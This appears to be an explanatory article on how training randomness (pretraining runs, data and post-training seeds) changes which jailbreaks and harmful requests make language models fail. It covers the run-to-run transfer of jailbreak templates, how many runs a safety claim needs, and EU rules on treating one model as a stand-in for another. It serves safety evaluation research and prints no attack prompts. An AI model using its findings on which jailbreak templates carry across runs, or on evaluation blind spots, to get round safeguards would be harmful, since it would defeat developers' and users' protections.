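This order held in all 25 recipes. Changing the post-training seed had almost no effect on the pattern. Repeating the pretraining on the same data changed it noticeably, and changing the data as well made only a little more difference.

To interpret these correlations, suppose each model's failure rate on a prompt is the sum of four unrelated parts: one common to all models, one from the data, one from the pretraining run and one from the post-training seed. The correlation between two models is then the share of the variation across prompts that comes from the parts they have in common. About 78% of the variation is common to all 150 models, because some prompts cause more failures than others. The remaining 22% differs between models, and we can divide it in the same way as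 the overall rate.

| Source of the difference between models | Share for the overall failure rate | Share for the pattern of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | about 15% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | about 78% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | about 7% |

The data has the largest influence on how often a model fails. The pretraining run has by far the largest influence on which prompts it fails on, apart from those that make every model fail. The post-training seed mainly changes how compliant a model is overall.

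Many of the prompts that make one model fail also work on models from other training runs. Chang and colleagues selected the 10% of prompts that most often made one model fail. A second model from the same pretraining run failed on them 99.4% as often as the first, and one from a different run of the same recipe failed 93.1% as often. The researchers chose the prompts using half of the first model's responses and measured its failure rate on the other half, so that chance failures in the first half would not inflate that rate.

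Individual prompts were less dependable. Of the prompts that worked at least nine times in ten on one model, 75.0% did so on another model from the same pretraining run, and 60.9% did so on a model from a different pretraining run of the same recipe. Changing only the post-training seed therefore changes much of the list of prompts that meet this strict standard, and a new pretraining run changes more of it.

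Attack rankings changed more sharply. Part of the prompt set combined 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates, which are wordings an attacker can reuse with different requests. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on a model with a new post-training seed in 67% of cases, but on a model from a new pretraining run in only 27% of cases.

The order of the templates could change between pretraining runs even when one had a large lead. When one template was ahead of another by 10 to 20 points on one model, a different pretraining run reversed the order 25.3% of the time, while a different post-training seed reversed it only 2.2% of the time. Leads of more than 20 points disappeared in 8.9% of comparisons between pretraining runs. Each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts, which adds some noise, but the comparisons between post-training seeds have the same noise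 and far fewer reversals.

The differences between runs also lie largely in which combinations of template and request work on each one, not just in how strong each template is or how hard each request is to refuse overall. Chang and colleagues estimated these two overall effects for each model and subtracted them. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation on these prompts by 0.210 before the subtraction and by 0.525 after it.

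These combinations are distinctive enough to identify a run. Each of the 75 pretraining runs had two models, post-trained with different seeds. Chang and colleagues used one model from each run as a reference and tried to match the other to it by comparing vulnerability profiles. They matched all 75 correctly, and 98% when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. They were much less reliable at identifying the dataset used in a run outside the reference group, succeeding in 24 of 50 cases, compared with the 2 expected from guessing.

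Models from different runs agreed more closely on plain harmful requests than on jailbreaks. On the dataset that Chang and colleagues studied in most detail, the correlation between runs was 0.890 for plain requests and 0.814 for jailbreaks. This fits the image results, in which models trained from different seeds differed more on data unlike the training examples. An evaluation that uses only plain requests could therefore overstate how similarly models from two runs respond to jailbreaks.

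### Rerunning the same seed

In the two reruns described earlier, Chang and colleagues reused one pretraining seed, which helps separate the effect of the seed from that of the particular run. The average correlation was 0.844, so reusing the seed recovered less than a fifth of the similarity that comes from sharing the run itself.

In short tests of the same setup, the weights differed after the first training step. By the end of pretraining, the first full rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. On harmless prompts, the models from the same seed were slightly less alike (correlation 0.819) than models from different seeds (0.851).

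The training runs had nearly identical loss curves, as Benning and Döring's theorem would lead one to expect. After the first 10,000 of about 69,000 steps, the reruns' loss on held-out text stayed within 0.011 of the average for the three original runs. A developer who compared only these curves would not have seen that the models failed on noticeably different jailbreaks.

Chang and colleagues found that sharing only the initialisation between runs had no detectable effect on the correlation between them. They estimated the effect at −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.006. Lévy's lemma applies more naturally to the initial weights than to any other part of the seed, yet fixing those weights did not detectably improve how well one run predicted another.

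Post-training was much more repeatable. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of 12 models with the same seeds, changing only how the software divided the work between processors. The corrected correlation between each new model and its original was practically 1. Kwok and colleagues likewise found that pretrained networks were usually less sensitive to small disturbances than newly initialised ones.

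### Judge errors and model size

The automatic judge overcounted non-refusals. Two of the authors labelled a sample of responses by hand and found that only about half of those the judge had marked as non-refusals really were, though it missed very few real ones. Correcting for this reduced the average failure rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

If the judge inflated every model's failure rate in the same proportion, the correction would lower the standard deviation between runs of a recipe from 3.44 points to about 1.8. If failure rates also followed a bell curve, only about 0.6% of models would be more than 5 points (0.05) from the mean, which would satisfy the evaluator's requirement. But the judge's error may have varied between models, and the hand-labelled samples were too small to check this for each one. Even at 1.8 points, at least three quarters of the variance would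 have to come from changes shared by many prompts.

Judge errors could also distort the correlations. Two models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistake on both and exaggerate their similarity. To test this, the two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. Sharing a pretraining run raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156 using their labels and by 0.203 using the judge's labels on the same responses. The 95% interval for the human result ran from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

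When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in the first stage of post-training with examples from other public sources, the effect of sharing a pretraining run barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178. They also repeated the comparison with smaller models. The correlation between different pretraining runs showed no clear trend with model size. It was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at a billion.

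These models all belong to one family, and leading models are far larger. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to shape a model's behaviour. Larger models might agree more across seeds, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' predictions converged across seeds late in training. Leading models also refuse much more often than these did, and the experiments do not show whether rare failures vary more or less between runs than common ones.

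### Stable averages and unstable lists

Part 4 of the argument requires the safety score to measure what the safety claim is about. An average failure rate is enough for some claims, such as an estimate of how many harmful responses a model will give to a known mix of requests. If a developer retrains the model and the rate stays within a percentage point or two, that estimate remains useful even if different requests now produce harmful responses.

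Other claims depend on which prompts a model fails on. A developer may say that a recipe produces models that resist a particular attack, or may use one model's failures to decide what to fix. Suppose two runs of a recipe each fail on 150 of 3,000 prompts, and 60% of the failures are the same, which is close to the share of highly reliable jailbreaks that carried over between pretraining runs. Both runs score 0.05, but they have only 90 failures in common, and each has 60 that the other doesn't.

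If the developer adds a filter that blocks exactly the 150 prompts found on the first run, that model's score on the evaluation drops to 0. If the developer then retrains and gets the second model, 60 prompts still work despite the filter, and the score is 0.02. An attacker needs to find only one of them. Even if the average score were strongly concentrated, testing the first model would not have helped the developer find those 60 prompts.

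## What a single evaluated run supports, and how many runs a wider claim needs

An evaluator can estimate how much seeds differ by training several models and comparing their scores, without any concentration theorem. Runs with independent seeds are a random sample of the networks a training recipe could produce, so ordinary sampling statistics apply no matter how sharply the score changes with the initialisation.

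### The error of one run

Suppose an evaluator draws m prompts at random from a large pool and grades one response to each. Let μ be the mean over seeds of the score a model would get on the whole pool, and let τ be the standard deviation of that score over seeds. One run with a randomly chosen seed gives an unbiased estimate of μ, with a variance of about

τ² + μ(1 − μ)/m.

The seed variance τ² comes from training, and the other term is sampling error from the limited number of prompts. If μ = 0.06 and τ = 0.02, then with 500 prompts the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.011 and the total error 0.023. Using 50,000 prompts cuts the sampling error to 0.001, but the total only falls to 0.020. Splitting the original 500 prompts evenly among four runs lowers the total to 0.015.

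An evaluator can estimate a single run's sampling error from how results vary across prompts, but estimating τ requires scores from more than one run.

Researchers also use the word "seed" for the randomness in a model's responses, so repeated evaluations of one checkpoint can be mistaken for repeated training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine fixed models 20 times each on mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Longer tests would remove much of this variation, because some of these are so short that one answer changes the score by about 3 points. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a safety fine-tuning method, generated five responses to each of 50 prompts from fixed weights because retraining every model with several seeds cost too much. The paper states that this "does not substitute for multi-seed retraining".

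Whether training or sampling contributes more error depends on the model and the test. In the experiments for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, training variance was roughly twice the sampling variance, so even unlimited test questions would have removed only about a third of the total variance. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models with seven billion weights each, changing only the initialisation. They report that the standard deviation over seeds was generally well below the 95% confidence interval for one model. But that interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a standard deviation over seeds can be smaller than the interval and still exceed one standard error. It did so on five of the 14 tests, including the usual version of MMLU (0.57 points against 0.37).

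*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that a single seed is sometimes enough, because other signals can show that seed variance must be small. In its example, the result varied little between prompts and changed by only about 1.6 points across a range of temperatures.

Steady results across prompts and temperatures don't show that a run is close to the mean across seeds. In the earlier recipe where half of all seeds score 0.02 and half score 0.42, every run could give steady results and still score 0.20 away from the mean. *What Broke & Why* itself rules out using a single seed to measure gains from training or to claim that a method is stable across runs. The exception therefore works best for claims about the checkpoint that was evaluated.

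### Runs needed to estimate the mean

Averaging K independent runs divides the variance by K. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the standard error fell from 3.44 points with one model to 1.99 with three models from separate pretraining runs. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 12 complete runs.

Models that share a pretrained checkpoint are not independent draws from the recipe. If an evaluator pretrains P models and post-trains each one Q times, the variance of the average is

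σ²(pre)/P + σ²(post)/PQ,

where σ(pre) and σ(post) are the standard deviations between pretraining runs and between post-training seeds, about 2.7 and 2.1 points for Chang and colleagues' models.

| Pretraining runs | Post-training runs from each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.4 |

Six models that share a pretraining run are only slightly better than one model.

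A few runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% upper bound on the true standard deviation is 4.4 times the measured one after three runs, 2.4 times after five and 1.6 times after ten. A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 2.5 measured standard deviations to each side with three runs and 0.7 with ten.

### Runs needed to rule out unsafe seeds

A good average does not show that unsafe seeds are rare. To test that, the evaluator can fix a threshold in advance and classify each run as safe or unsafe. If a fraction q of seeds are unsafe, the probability that n independent runs are all safe is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound after n safe runs:

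q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true fraction were higher than this, n runs would include at least one unsafe model more than 95% of the time.

| Runs, all safe | 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

At 95% confidence, one safe run excludes only training recipes that produce unsafe models more than 95% of the time. If n runs are all safe and n is large, the upper bound on the fraction of unsafe seeds is about 3/n, so showing that fewer than one seed in a million is unsafe would take about three million safe runs.

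The bound assumes that the evaluation detects every unsafe model. If it detects only 80% of them, the bound after 59 safe runs rises from just under 5% to 6.2%. A single unsafe result also raises the bound, so an evaluator who wants to allow for one and keep the bound below 5% must plan for 93 runs.

Assuming a bell curve would give much stronger results. Suppose ten runs average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the threshold is 0.05, six standard deviations above the mean. Under a bell curve, unsafe seeds would be extremely rare. But if 10% of seeds belonged to a separate, unsafe cluster, ten runs would miss that cluster 35% of the time, and the small measured spread would then be misleading.

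### What repetition costs

Madaan and colleagues did ten pretraining runs, each using 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds. Each run took about 60 hours, or 15,300 GPU-hours. All ten took about 153,000 GPU-hours, and 59 such runs would take about 900,000.

Evaluating one model on 13 benchmarks took eight processors about three and a half hours, or 0.2% of the compute used to train it.

Cost has for years limited how often researchers repeat training with different seeds. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open language models for research, explains that training 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million, so the project trained one copy of each model.

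Studying seeds takes much less compute with small models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for groups of five models with 300 million weights each. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initialisation and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initialisation did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Five runs are too few to rank the two sources, but these figures suggest that either one alone produces most of the variation, as in the earlier image experiments.

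An earlier estimate of seed variance can make a single new run much more informative. If previous work had established that τ is 0.0344, a score of 0.28 from one run would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.35, ignoring sampling error. This interval assumes that τ is the same for the new recipe.

Madaan and colleagues give some reason to think that such estimates carry over to longer training. The spread between their models stayed fairly constant as performance improved, and they suggest that it may extrapolate. However, all their benchmarks measured capabilities, and the MMLU result shows how extrapolation could fail. After 210 billion tokens, their models scored 25.86% on a test where random guessing gives 25%, so the measured spread was mostly between models performing near chance. A larger model that they trained for longer improved suddenly at about 800 billion tokens.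 If models trained from different seeds make such a jump at different times, the spread around it could be much larger than the earlier runs indicate.

Safety tests have the same problem. A proxy model that is too weak to carry out a cyberattack cannot show how often larger models from different seeds would carry one out.

### Three claims about safety

"This checkpoint is safe to deploy" is a claim about one checkpoint, so testing it doesn't require a second training run. Any extra money is better spent on more varied prompts, stronger attacks and tests of the model in its intended setting.

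Showing that a safety method works requires retraining with different seeds, and the number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3.44 points across seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about eight runs of each method. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 47 runs of each. Large effects, such as the increase in harmfulness in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, need far fewer.

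*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026), which tests safety fine-tuning of selected parts of a model, repeated every experiment with three seeds and averaged the results. Three seeds are better than one, but they do not vary the pretraining run. If a method is meant to work on many models, testing it on several pretrained models is more useful than adding seeds on one. If a method had no effect and each result were equally likely to go either way, the chance of seven independently pretrained models all improving would be 1 in 128.

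A claim that the next run of a recipe will be safe is a prediction about a model that does not exist yet. Suppose a developer tests n runs and, if all are safe, releases the next one untested. If a fraction q of seeds are unsafe, the probability that all n tested runs are safe and the developer then releases an unsafe model is (1 − q)ⁿq. This probability is highest when q = 1/(n + 1), where it is 25% for n = 1, about 11% for n = 3, 3.5% for n = 10 and 0.6% for n = 59.

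The developer can avoid most of this risk by testing the new model before release. Automated tests would cost very little compared with the training run. Expert red-teaming, in which people search for ways to make the model misbehave, takes more time, so developers have more reason to rely on an earlier model's results for red-teaming.

### When European rules let one model stand in for another

European rules allow this to some extent. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The chapter concerns what the Commission describes as the small number of providers of the most advanced models. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office could enforce the law's obligations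 for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests to developers three weeks later.

The chapter lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about it and have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

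1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase.

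A model that qualifies does not need testing by independent outside evaluators before release, and the developer does not have to give such evaluators free access afterwards. The developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its safety report if the model qualifies for every identified risk. The developer must justify the comparison to the AI Office, and the exemption does not cover the developer's own evaluations.

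These conditions compare two particular model versions, so sharing a recipe is not enough, but a second run of an approved recipe could meet them fairly easily. Light capability benchmarks could easily fail to show that different jailbreaks work on the two models, as the loss curves did in Chang and colleagues' reruns. The third condition covers safeguards, but a developer who has not compared the two models on jailbreaks may not know of any difference.

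The chapter requires a safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error. It does not mention training randomness, but developers could include seed variance in the margin. It also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which means being able to repeat the evaluation, not the training.

The benchmark condition could also exclude a harmless rerun. Two runs of one recipe are equally likely to score higher on any given benchmark. With five unrelated benchmarks and no margin, the new run would meet the condition, by scoring no higher on any of the five, only about 3% of the time. The chapter avoids this by letting developers disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Knowing the seed variance of each benchmark would help them decide which increases are minor.

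### The debate about path dependence

Alignment researchers discuss a broader version of this question as *path dependence*, which is how much a model's final behaviour depends on details of how training unfolded. When path dependence is high, networks that learn different features first may end up with different solutions. When it is low, the order in which features are learned makes no lasting difference, either because all training paths lead to the same solution or because a better solution appears late in training and replaces earlier ones.

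Low path dependence would make one seed more representative, and laboratories with similar recipes could expect similar models. High path dependence would make results less consistent between laboratories, but if early features persist, a safety test halfway through training is a better guide to the finished model, and a correction at that stage is more likely to last.

Path dependence can differ between properties of the same models. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the loss is consistent with low path dependence, but the ranking of jailbreak templates is consistent with high path dependence.

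Kirk argues in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* that fine-tuning the largest language models is probably path-dependent. The argument relies on linear mode connectivity, the absence of a loss barrier between two networks. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often lack this property, whereas copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, usually have it. In some studies, connected models also generalised in similar ways. Kirk reasons that large language models see their training data only about once and stop far from convergence, so they should resemble BERT more than RoBERTa.

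Kirk presents this as speculation, and later evidence is mixed. The close agreement between Chang and colleagues' post-training seeds is evidence against it, although their models were trained on about 100 tokens per weight and might count as heavily pretrained. Some of Kwok and colleagues' results for BERT also show the opposite of the trend Kirk describes. But the differences between fine-tuning seeds in the emergent-misalignment experiments support Kirk's conclusion for some models.

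Agreement across seeds is not conclusive either, because a small deliberate change to training might still lead to a different result. In one toy example, a network trained with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps learned a different boundary between two classes than a network trained without it. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed.

Suppose only one seed in 10¹⁵ leads to a certain outcome. Trying seeds at random would almost certainly fail to produce that outcome, but a simple change to the training procedure might produce it every time. Some researchers count this as path dependence. Others use the term only for variation under the original procedure, where the path would make almost no difference.

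Fifty-nine safe runs put an upper bound on the share of unsafe seeds for one training recipe, but the bound no longer applies if someone changes the recipe or tampers with the data. Even without tampering, a developer who retrains a few months later has often updated the data, software or hyperparameters, so the new model is not another draw from the recipe that the evaluator sampled.
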